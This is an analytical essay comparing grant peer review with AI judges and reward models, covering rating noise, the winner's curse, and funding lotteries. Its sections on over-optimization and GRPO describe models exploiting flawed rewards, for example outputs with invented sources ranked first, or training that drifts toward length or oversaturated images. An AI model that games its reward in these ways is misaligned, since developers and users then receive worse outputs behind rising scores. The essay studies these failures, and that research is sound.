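The evidence comes from two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, the same person's ratings of two nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful requests were, one gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

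These inconsistencies don't all cancel out. Less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The link between consistency and harm ratings could be partly mechanical, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The division into types is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of 44 changed ratings in PRISM as non-attitudes, but they selected these cases because the ratings changed, so the figure does not show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought the content gave people any basis for a preference.

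Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with questions about values, which much of their data covers. Preferences between two excellent answers could plausibly be unstable too, but their analysis does not test this.

Suppose 25 annotators split 13 to 12 over two answers. They might hold firm but opposite preferences, or they might all be guessing. Asking them again would show which, as with the grant reviewers who scored the same proposals twice. If the preferences are firm, the developer has to decide whose standard to follow or build a model that serves both groups. If the annotators are guessing, their choices give no reason to train the model towards either answer.

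Repeating a question will not reveal whether annotators understand it differently, because each may apply their own meaning consistently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In that case, Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the question instead of treating the disagreement as a difference in values.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better statistical models would not fully solve these problems, because even a model that gives each annotator a separate noise level treats a non-attitude as a noisy measurement of a preference that does not exist. They do accept the statistical approach for weak preferences. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that as a mild preference for A.

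### Where the comparison with grant review fails

A developer can get many more judgements than a funder can. Asking an AI judge for another hundred verdicts costs little, as does generating new answers to compare. With enough verdicts, the developer can measure small average differences. Petrov and colleagues estimate that even for the two models furthest apart on conceptual simplicity, the judge would prefer the higher-rated model's proof only 65% of the time. A single verdict would be weak evidence of that difference, but they combine hundreds for each model.

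Expert judgements still take a lot of time. GDPval used nine comparisons per model for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour. That comes to about 2,000 hours for one model, or a year of full-time work.

An AI judge also repeats its errors far more often than a grant panel, because a developer may use the same judge for millions of comparisons, whereas panels change and their members make different mistakes. In one of Petrov and colleagues' examples, two people rated a pair of nearly identical proofs as equally demanding to compute, but the AI judge rated one as more demanding, probably because that proof set out its calculations at greater length. Petrov and colleagues expect such errors to average out over many comparisons, but a consistent tendency to mistake longer written calculations for harder ones would not average out. GDPval's grader may have a similar bias. It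 agreed less with experts when judging work by capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses.

Finally, the model being judged adapts to the judge. Grant applicants also learn what panels like, but they see few decisions, while a model in training is scored constantly. In Zhang and colleagues' longer training runs on health and finance questions, models trained with the simplest rubrics improved at first and then declined, both in the reference judge's comparisons and on separate benchmarks. The accuracy figures in the rubric table came from answers by models that weren't trained on those rubrics, so they may overstate how well the reward works once a model has adapted to it.

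## What ranking errors at the top do to selection and training

An unreliable score is still worth using if its errors are random. Drawing 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score gives a better answer, on average, than picking one at random, however noisy the score is. This is not guaranteed when the judge consistently overrates certain outputs, because drawing more answers or training longer then yields more of those outputs.

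### Best-of-16 with random error

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution. The best of 16 answers is then 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so a perfect ranking gains 1.77. If the score contains independent, normally distributed error, the expected gain is

gain = √R × 1.77

R is the score's reliability, and its square root is the correlation between score and true quality. The gain is 1.38 at a reliability of 0.61, the NIH figure for three reviewers, and 1.03 at 0.34, the figure for one reviewer. Only a third of the variance in the single reviewer's scores reflects real quality, but selecting by those scores still produces 58% of the possible gain. Any one selection is much less dependable, and the winner is worse than the average answer about one time in eight.

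Drawing more answers helps only slowly. The expected maximum of N standard normal draws never exceeds √(2 ln N), a classical limit that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. With a perfect ranking, going from 16 answers to 1,000 raises the expected gain from 1.77 to 3.24 standard deviations. Better scoring can be more efficient. Three independent judgements of each of 16 answers work as well as a single judgement of each of nearly 70, but three verdicts from one AI judge don't count as independent.

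The candidates may already have passed a screen that removed the weak ones. In the table, the screen has cut the variance of true quality to a quarter of its original value, as in the earlier example of range restriction. Gains are in standard deviations of true quality before screening.

| Candidates | Score | Reliability | True gain of the winner | Winner's score above the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
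| All answers | Perfect | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| All answers | Three reviewers | 0.61 | 1.38 | 2.26 |
| All answers | One reviewer | 0.34 | 1.03 | 3.03 |
| Screened answers | Perfect | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Screened answers | Three reviewers | 0.28 | 0.47 | 1.67 |
| Screened answers | One reviewer | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.61 |

After screening, a single reviewer's scores achieve only a third of the possible gain. But there is also less to lose. The noise costs 0.58 standard deviations among the screened answers and 0.74 among all of them. (The table treats screened quality as normal. The top slice of a normal distribution has a longer upper tail, so the real gains would be slightly larger.)

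### The winner's curse

The last column of the table is higher than the true gain unless the score is perfect. With one reviewer and no screening, the winner's score is 3.03 above the average but its quality is only 1.03 above, so about two thirds of its apparent lead is luck. This is the winner's curse. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if no judge is biased, because a lucky error helped it win.

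When quality and error are normal and independent, the correction is to multiply the winner's lead over the average by the reliability. The developer can then estimate how good the winner probably is, but the correction doesn't improve the choice, because shrinking every lead by the same fraction leaves the order unchanged. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same distinction between estimation and selection in randomized experiments. Regret, the shortfall from the best available option, depends only on which option the experimenter picks, not on its estimated value.

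*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, scored them on a fixed set of test items and adopted the highest-scoring one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 items that the loop had never used. The loop's own score was higher than accuracy on these new items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

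Their experiments also show that random error, which only shrinks the gain over a random pick from the same candidates, can leave one worse off than keeping what one already has. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were better than the instructions they would replace, so a winning rewrite was often a harmful one with a lucky score. On Banking77, which tests classification of bank customers' questions, the loops with 16 test items raised their own scores by 12.5 points, while accuracy on fresh items ended 0.6 points below the start, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who replaces a good model with the highest-scoring of several new versions takes the same risk.

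### Over-optimization

Systematic error behaves differently. Suppose that one answer in 100 contains an impressive but invented source, and that the judge always ranks such an answer first. These answers are really one standard deviation worse than the average of the others, which the judge ranks perfectly. Expected quality then depends on how many answers the developer draws:

| Answers drawn | Chance that at least one has an invented source | Expected quality of the winner |
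|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.36 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.71 |

This judge would put about 98% of random pairs in the right order. A judge with purely random error and a reliability of 0.34 would order only 70% correctly, but it would still gain about 1.65 when choosing from 256 answers. Developers usually test a judge by its accuracy on ordinary pairs, but that accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of results under strong selection.

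The drop in quality in the table is a case of over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized against the proxies, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

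gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant a measures how much the proxy helps at first, and b how quickly its errors catch up. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b.

The gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Best-of-n rarely gets that far, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, then by this formula a developer would have to draw about 50 billion to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

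Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise could not have caused the fall in quality, since expected quality would then always rise with the score. They attribute the fall mostly to the proxies failing on unfamiliar outputs. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Their design leaves out another source of error, the gap between what annotators choose and what people really want.

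Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and added the amount of training data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as

√(smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once ln M is the smaller, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed a straight line in √(ln M). That quantity grows by only about 40% when the data grow 500-fold, so collecting more of the same comparisons is a slow way to push the peak higher. The pattern persisted when random noise flipped a third of the labels, although the fit was a little looser. Aouad and colleagues located each peak with the gold score, which a real developer cannot see, so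 their gains are the best case.

A judge does not have to favour bad answers to cause over-optimization. It is enough for its scores to be more erratic on them. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers' scores vary more, accuracy rises with n and then falls. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

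n* = exp((difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2, their highest scores catch up with those of the correct answers at about 270,000 answers. If it is 1.3, they catch up at about 260. Yano and colleagues used six current reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had a larger spread. The study covers only answers that are right or wrong, but flashy mediocre answers could overtake excellent ones in the same way.

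### Why heavy-tailed error is worse

How far selection can go wrong also depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed. When a score is the sum of quality and an independent, light-tailed error, an extremely high score usually means that both were high. When the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, an extremely high score almost always comes from an enormous error and is almost no evidence of quality.

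Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about selecting outputs that score above a threshold. If the tail of the scoring error is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound.

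They also proved that a KL penalty does not prevent the bad outcome. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², so one output in 100 million has an error above 10,000. A model that raises the frequency of such outputs to one in 1,000 adds at least 10 points to its average score, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01. The other 999 in 1,000 are no better than before. If the score followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50, which the penalty could discourage.

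The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for token sequences with extreme rewards found none. But both models were small, and the reassuring results require errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors fall on poor outputs, so the lowest-quality output gets the highest score. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as a rubric score, rules out heavy tails, but it would not have helped with the invented sources, because they only had to rank first.

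In the cases that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes, optimization stays useful when the distribution of quality has a heavier tail than the distribution of error. Screening makes this condition harder to meet, since it may narrow the range of quality but not the range of error.

### The theorem in *Chasing the Tail*

Zhang and colleagues focus on strong answers because of a theorem. They measure true quality from 0 to 1 and assume that the starting model's outputs are spread evenly over that range, so an output with a quality of 0.9 is better than 90% of them. Average quality after training is then the chance that the trained model's output beats one of the starting model's, which they call the win rate. The proxy reward ranks some outputs in the wrong order, but its scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1.

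Training with a KL penalty of strength β has a known solution. It multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Because the scores have the same distribution whichever outputs are out of order, the KL divergence depends only on β. This makes it possible to compare an accurate proxy and a faulty one at the same distance from the starting model. Expected quality is a weighted average:

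expected quality = ∫₀¹ q(s) e^(s/β) ds ÷ ∫₀¹ e^(s/β) ds

Here q(s) is the true quality of outputs with a score of s. With a correct ranking, q(s) = s.

When 1/β = 100, an output with a score of 1.0 gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of one with a score of 0.9, so the result depends almost entirely on the top tenth of the scores. With a correct ranking, expected quality is 0.99 and the KL divergence is about 3.6, both the same as for best-of-100. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that the best of N outputs has an expected rank of N/(N + 1), which is 0.99 for N = 100.

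Now suppose the proxy reverses the top 10% and ranks everything else correctly. In that band q(s) = 1.9 − s, so the outputs with the highest scores are really at the 90th percentile. The average score is still 0.99, and expected quality is 1.9 − 0.99, or 0.91. Reversing the bottom 10% instead would leave it at 0.99. If the proxy had put the top 10% in random order, expected quality would be 0.95, so a random order at the top costs half as much as a reversed one. (Giving these outputs equal scores, which a later section examines, would also avoid the reversal.)

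With the top 10% reversed, quality peaks at about 0.925 when 1/β is near 30, then declines as optimization gets stronger. It never falls below 0.90, because every output in the misordered band is at least that good. Zhang and colleagues write that the win rate collapses when the proxy is wrong about the best outputs, but how far it can fall depends on the width of the misordered band.

The exponential weighting favors outputs with high scores, whatever their actual quality. Suppose a proxy swaps the scores of the best 1% and worst 1% of outputs. At 1/β = 100, expected quality drops from 0.99 to about 0.36, far more than when the proxy reverses the order of the whole top 10%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough for good training. That holds in their examples, where the proxy never gives a poor output a top score. A developer whose judge sometimes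 gives poor outputs top scores would gain more from correcting those errors than from refining the order among excellent outputs. The training experiments by Zhang and colleagues can't show which matters more, because the refined rubrics also did better on weak answers.

Any continuous measure of quality can be converted to percentiles, so assuming that quality is uniform is not very restrictive. The more important assumption is that every percentile is worth the same, so that going from the 90th to the 99th is worth as much as going from the 50th to the 59th. If quality is normal and the developer cares about standard deviations instead, the correct ranking gives an average of about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the reversed one about 1.34, so the errors remove nearly half of the gain. The loss is larger when a single outstanding result is worth more than all the good ones,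 as in a search for new proofs or drugs. For routine customer service replies, nobody might notice the difference between 0.91 and 0.99.

Some newer training methods put even more weight on rare high scores. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora et al., 2026) maximizes the average logarithm of the chance of exceeding each reward level, so a level that 1% of outputs reach counts 100 times as much as in ordinary training. When the task was to rewrite programs to run faster, two standard methods learned to copy the original program, which got a safe but mediocre reward. With the new method, the best of 1,024 rewrites ran 7.7 times faster than the original on average. The reward came from running the programs against tests and measuring their simulated speed, so it was hard for a bad rewrite to score high. With an unreliable judge, the same weighting would also reinforce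 the rare outputs that the judge overrates.

### How group normalization stretches small differences

Training can also exaggerate differences too small to matter. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, the model writes a group of outputs for each prompt. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that output more or less probable:

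advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a reward model gives eight nearly equal outputs scores of 0.797, 0.798, 0.799, and so on up to 0.804. The mean is 0.8005 and the standard deviation is about 0.0023, so the best output has an advantage of 0.0035 ÷ 0.0023, or about 1.53, and the worst has −1.53. A group with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, and so on up to 0.8 has the same advantages. Its differences are 100 times larger, but the algorithm reinforces the best output and discourages the worst just as strongly in both cases. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that in a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference, so any gap produces the same pair of advantages.

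The amplified differences may be mostly noise. Suppose the reward model's random error has a standard deviation of 0.002. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a group, almost none of the learning signal is noise. If true quality's standard deviation is only 0.001, noise makes up 80% of the variance in the advantages. The division makes the two groups' signals equally large, whereas without it the second group's would be about 2% as large as the first's.

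Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and blame it for failures in training image generators. Reward models gave very similar scores to images made from the same prompt, and as training continued, the scores rose while the images got worse. Training with one reward model produced oversaturated colours, and training with another produced unnaturally dark images. These flaws look like the result of fixed preferences in the reward models, since random errors would favour dark images in one group and bright ones in the next. Even a small preference, once amplified, pushes training in the same direction at every step, while amplified random noise mainly makes training less stable.

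To fix this, they compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. This does not remove the stretching. If the comparisons rank eight nearly identical images consistently, the images' win rates are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the advantages again range from −1.53 to 1.53. Any improvement must therefore come from the pairwise judge being more accurate or less biased than the separate scores.

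*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) provides a more direct test by dropping the division from GRPO. With a standard reward model, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 57.0% to 61.2%. On creative writing prompts, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. An AI judge decided both results. On mathematics problems with an exact reward of 0 or 1, dropping the division made little difference. This is expected, because the rewards in a group of eight then have a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.50 unless they are all equal, so there are no tiny differences for the division to magnify.

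Normalization does not always do harm. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes recommendation models whose reward is the share of survey respondents who named an item. In the worst case, an item named by one of 40 respondents receives the same advantage as one named by all 40. One training run broke down without a control on output length, but another model trained normally with that control, and scaling within groups helped. Developers already use several variants of the algorithm. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the important difference between three of them is how they treat the group's standard deviation.

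The problem is likely to grow as a model improves. Early in training, a group often contains both good and bad outputs, and the division changes little. Once nearly all eight outputs are good, more groups have tightly clustered scores, and a larger share of the training signal comes from distinctions the reward model cannot make reliably.

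## Lotteries among the best grant applications

When a panel cannot tell the leading applications apart, it can choose among them by lottery. Research funders have run these partial lotteries since at least 2013. *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), a Chinese account of a feature in *Nature*, reports that an institute in London has listed more than a dozen funders that use or have tested one, with 11 cases since 2022. The awards range from a few thousand dollars to more than a million.

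### Where funders put the draw

The designs differ mainly in how much they leave to chance:

- The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses a draw to break ties at the funding line. Panels score the applications, the best ones win outright, and only those that the scores cannot separate from the line may enter the draw.
- New Zealand's Health Research Council draws among all eligible applications for its Explorer grants, worth NZ$150,000 each (about US$87,000). The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a similar scheme for small grants in the humanities and social sciences, which began in 2022. Assessors check only whether an application meets a quality threshold. About 60% do, and all of these have the same chance of an award.
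- A German foundation for innovation in university teaching holds its draw before anyone writes a full application. Applicants send a short outline, the winners of the draw write full proposals, and reviewers choose among those.

Under one intermediate design, the UK's Natural Environment Research Council can draw lots among highly competitive proposals rated just below its top tier (NERC, 2025).

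### How the Swiss method forms the draw group

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, build on the score model introduced earlier, with its quality, leniency and error. A Bayesian model combines the scores with an assumption about how much proposals and assessors vary. For each proposal, it produces a range of plausible qualities instead of a single estimate. From these ranges, one can calculate the chance that any proposal is better than any other, and then its expected rank:

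expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the chance that the other one is at least as good

If proposal A has a 40% chance of being no better than B and a 10% chance of being no better than C, its expected rank is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1, or 1.5.

The funder then sorts the proposals by expected rank and sets a provisional funding line at the last one it can afford. Each proposal has a 50% credible interval, a range with a 50% probability of containing its true rank. The funder accepts proposals whose interval lies entirely on the better side of the line and rejects those whose interval lies entirely on the worse side. The rest may enter a draw.

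Heyard and colleagues applied the method to a 2020 round of fellowships for young researchers, in which five panels could fund 32 of the 79 applications they discussed. Only four of the 32 awards would have been decided by chance. Three panels would have needed no draw. The medicine panel would have funded its top five applications outright and drawn two of the next four, while the science and engineering panel would have funded its top four and drawn two of the next four.

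The draws are small partly because of the 50% interval, which Heyard and colleagues call a political choice. Under this rule, a proposal can be rejected without entering the draw even if its chance of truly ranking above the line is nearly 25% under the model. With the more common 95% interval, that limit would be 2.5%, and many more proposals would enter the draw.

The statistical model is useful even without a lottery. In simulations with 10 assessors and 50 proposals, the mean squared error of the ranks was 3.7 with the simplest version of the model and 4.3 with plain averages. A funder would still get that improvement if it funded proposals in order of expected rank.

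### Selection from quality intervals

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) show in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that such a model cannot by itself justify a draw. If the funder trusts the model, there is always a group of proposals it could pick without a draw and do at least as well on average. This is because the expected value of a draw is an average over the groups it might select, and the best of those groups is worth at least as much as the average.

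Their own method, MERIT, is for a funder that does not trust any probability model but can give each proposal a quality interval. The interval might run from the proposal's lowest score to its highest, or cover the averages that result from leaving out one reviewer at a time. The funder ranks one proposal above another only if its interval lies entirely above the other's, and treats their order as unknown if the intervals overlap.

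MERIT chooses the selection probabilities that maximize the expected number of truly top proposals funded in the worst case, which is the least favourable true ranking consistent with the intervals. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose interval lies entirely above the funded proposal's interval. A lottery among all proposals above a threshold does not guarantee this, so an outstanding proposal can lose to a barely acceptable one.

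Suppose ten proposals compete for three awards and all ten intervals overlap. Any fixed choice of three could miss all of the true top three. A draw with equal chances selects an average of 0.9 proposals from the true top three, whatever the real order.

In simulations based on the Swiss scoring model, MERIT picked about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss rule did. Under the least favourable order, the share it picked was up to 19 percentage points higher, but MERIT was designed to maximize that worst-case share. A funder that cares more about average results than about the worst case has little reason to prefer MERIT.

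The guarantees also depend on the quality of the intervals. An interval from the lowest to the highest score tends to widen with each added reviewer, so a funder that paid for more reviews could leave more decisions to the lottery. Intervals based on leaving out one reviewer have less of this problem.

Adding an award can also reduce an applicant's chances. Suppose A's interval lies above those of C and D but overlaps B's, and B's overlaps all the others. With one award, either A or B could be the best, so each has a chance of one half. With two awards, A is certain to be in the top two and wins outright. B, C and D then have equal chances of the second award, so B's chance falls to a third. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss rule to real SNSF applications, raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 cut some applications' chances from 0.75 to 0.52. They prove that no method can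 always avoid this and also always achieve the best possible worst-case result.

### The effect of one reviewer's point

Supporters hope that a lottery will make small differences in scores matter less. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested this by changing one reviewer's score by one point and recalculating every candidate's chance of selection. The table gives the largest change they found when 10% of candidates could be selected. For the two conferences, the task was to choose talks from the accepted papers.

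| Data | MERIT | Swiss rule |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| SNSF grant applications | 0.47 | 0.92 |

These are the worst cases from a search of all possible one-point changes, so a typical change matters much less. The test also used intervals based on leaving out one reviewer instead of the SNSF's own Bayesian intervals, so the 0.92 does not describe the SNSF's procedure. With an ordinary funding line, one point can move an application's chance of funding from 0 to 1. The lotteries are less sensitive than that, but one point can still move an application into the draw from just outside it, where it had no chance.

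In response, Goldberg and colleagues propose the Clipped Linear Lottery, which makes the chance of selection rise steadily with the score:

chance = slope × average score + constant, limited to between 0 and 1

The constant is whatever makes the chances add up to the number of awards. Suppose four proposals have average scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and there are two awards. With a slope of 2, the constant is −0.6 and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the second proposal's average rises to 0.45, its chance rises only to 0.25 and the third's drops only to 0.75.

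If the chance of selection rises more slowly with the average score, each reviewer's score affects the outcome less, but more candidates enter the draw. A conference with three reviewers per paper and a ten-point scale might want one point from one reviewer to change a paper's chance of acceptance by at most 0.1. That point moves the average by a third of a point, so the chance must rise from 0 to 1 over at least ten such steps, or about 3.3 points. The average scores of accepted papers at ICLR and NeurIPS are so close that most of these papers would enter the draw.

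Goldberg and colleagues prove that no equally smooth rule can do much better in the worst case. If a funder accepts 10% of applications, the best possible rule could reduce the worst-case loss by at most about 10%, unless the funder demands extreme smoothness. But they measure the loss in reviewers' scores, which they treat as the candidate's value. The result shows how to limit one reviewer's influence with little loss in those scores, but it doesn't show how much true quality is lost by using the lottery.

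### What happened when funders tried it

The British Academy received about 600 applications before it introduced the lottery and over 1,100 in the round before its April 2025 report. By 2025–26 the number had reached 1,257, according to 冯. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards from 11% to 17%. For Black or Black British researchers, the share of applications rose from 3% to 4% and the share of awards from 2% to 3%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the same years could have contributed.

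Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used a stronger design, comparing the change in small grant applications with the change over the same years in applications to two of the Academy's fellowship schemes. Applications rose by about 500 a year, with a disproportionate increase among Asian and British Asian researchers. The comparison makes it more likely that the lottery caused these changes, although fellowships attract people at particular career stages and might have followed a different trend anyway.

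The lottery seems to have changed who applied much more than how well each group did. Asian researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the change. Everyone in the draw has the same chance, so the gap under the lottery must come from the quality threshold or from luck.

Luebber, Krach and colleagues studied the German scheme Freiraum in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025). Women made up 40.8% of applicants in 2022, before the lottery was introduced, and about 45% in each of the next two years. Their share of awards rose from 38.0% to 46.6% and then 47.4%.

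This is also a before-and-after comparison, and the earlier procedure was unusual. In 2022 the foundation accepted only the first 600 full proposals to arrive and sent those to review. Women may have applied more often because the race to submit had ended or because the first application was now so short. The increase in awards is also uncertain. Luebber and colleagues tested only for a rise and obtained p-values of 0.047 and 0.043, which would roughly double in a test that allowed for a change in either direction.

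Women submitted one in six of the proposals that the Volkswagen Foundation approved before 2017, and one in four of those it approved under a partial lottery, in line with their share of applications. Their participation also grew in the later rounds, so the increase could reflect fairer selection, a change in who applied, or both.

Luebber and colleagues estimate that the 2024 German round cost €4.19 million in applicants', reviewers' and administrators' time, 68% less than the €13.13 million that ordinary review of full proposals would have cost. They simulated the higher figure because the foundation never ran that procedure. The simulation depends on a survey that asked applicants how likely they would have been to write a full proposal without the draw, and only 16% of them answered.

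The lottery may not have saved applicants' time. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending an average of 10.7 hours on an outline and 72 on a full proposal. At those rates, the 6,033 outlines and 461 full proposals of 2024 took about 98,000 hours in total. The 600 full proposals of 2022, before the lottery, would have taken about 43,000, not counting the work of people who were too late to submit.

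None of these trials measured the quality of the funded research. The British Academy says three years was too short to do so because its grants last up to two years. Luebber and colleagues did not have permission to read the proposals. Reviewers told them the proposals were about as good as expected, but no one compared them with proposals submitted under another procedure.

Stafford, Rombach and Hind (2023) warn in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* that, for many possible outcomes, a randomized trial of the lottery itself would have to be very large. In the NIH data described earlier, citations vary so much from grant to grant that a trial would need nearly 7,000 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in average citations. Less skewed measures would need fewer grants. Stafford (2025) nevertheless includes project quality in a core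 set of outcomes for funding experiments.

Funders could, with little extra effort, record the panel's ranking of the applications in the draw before drawing. If higher-ranked winners later did no better than lower-ranked ones, funders would have lost little by drawing lots instead of following the ranking. Comparing winners with losers would instead show how the money itself affects a researcher. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, welcome lotteries partly because they allow this second comparison.

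### What a draw costs in expected quality

A lottery adds no information about the applications. If the scores of applications in the lottery are related to quality at all, even as weakly as Fang and colleagues found among the top 20% of NIH grants, the funder gives up some expected quality by ignoring the scores.

How much a funder loses by holding a lottery among the best applications depends on how many enter the draw and on how value is distributed. Suppose the funder can support 20% of applications, and three reviewers' average scores have a reliability of 0.61. The table shows how much of the gain from funding the top 20% of scores, rather than drawing from all applications, the funder keeps. Value is normally distributed in the middle column and heavy-tailed in the last, where the logarithm of value is normal with a standard deviation of 2, so the best 1% of applications produce 37%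 of all the value.

| How the funder selects | Gain kept, normal value | Gain kept, heavy-tailed value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% of scores | 100% | 100% |
| Top 15% outright, then a draw for half of the next 10% | 98% | 99% |
| Draw among the top 30% | 83% | 65% |
| Draw among the top 60% | 46% | 22% |

A lottery that only breaks ties at the funding line loses almost no value, whether or not a few projects produce most of it, because the lottery decides few awards and the highest-scoring applications are still funded without a draw. A broad draw loses far more when a few projects produce most of the value. In a draw among the top 60%, even the most promising application has a two-in-three chance of going unfunded.

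The calculation assumes that reviewers make purely random errors. If they mark down risky projects, and those projects are the most likely to produce exceptional results, a broad draw loses less than calculated and might even gain. Li and Agha found that NIH scores were most informative about the most cited papers, which is evidence against this, at least for NIH.

Drawing lots before review lowers the expected quality of the winners even more. Germany's 2024 round had 5,792 eligible applicants and 152 awards. If three reviewers had scored full proposals from all of them, the 152 with the best scores would have been about 1.81 standard deviations better than the average applicant. Choosing 152 from 461 randomly drawn proposals reduces that to 0.86. Using the saved time to assign more reviewers to each remaining proposal, as Luebber and colleagues suggest, would recover only part of the difference.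 With nearly 40 reviewers each, which would take as many reviews as scoring all 5,792, the winners would be 1.07 standard deviations better than average. The real gap is probably smaller, since fewer people would have written a full proposal without the draw.

### Reasons to accept that cost

*Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) argues for a lottery on the grounds that panels cannot accurately rank the best applications. A lottery acknowledges this openly, and it can make rejections more informative. The British Academy used to give unsuccessful applicants no feedback, but now tells them whether they missed the quality threshold or lost the draw. Some of those who lost the draw mention that they met the threshold when they apply elsewhere. But a funder can be just as honest by publishing the uncertainty in its rankings and still funding the applications most likely to be best, so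 honesty alone does not justify a lottery.

Saving reviewers' time is a better reason for a lottery, provided that it doesn't attract too many extra applications. Panels can stop debating differences that they cannot resolve, and Heyard and colleagues add that such debates allow more bias. The British Academy's assessors now have an easier task, since they only apply a threshold, but they have nearly twice as many applications to check. The Academy does not report how long each application now takes, so it is unclear whether the assessors' total work has fallen.

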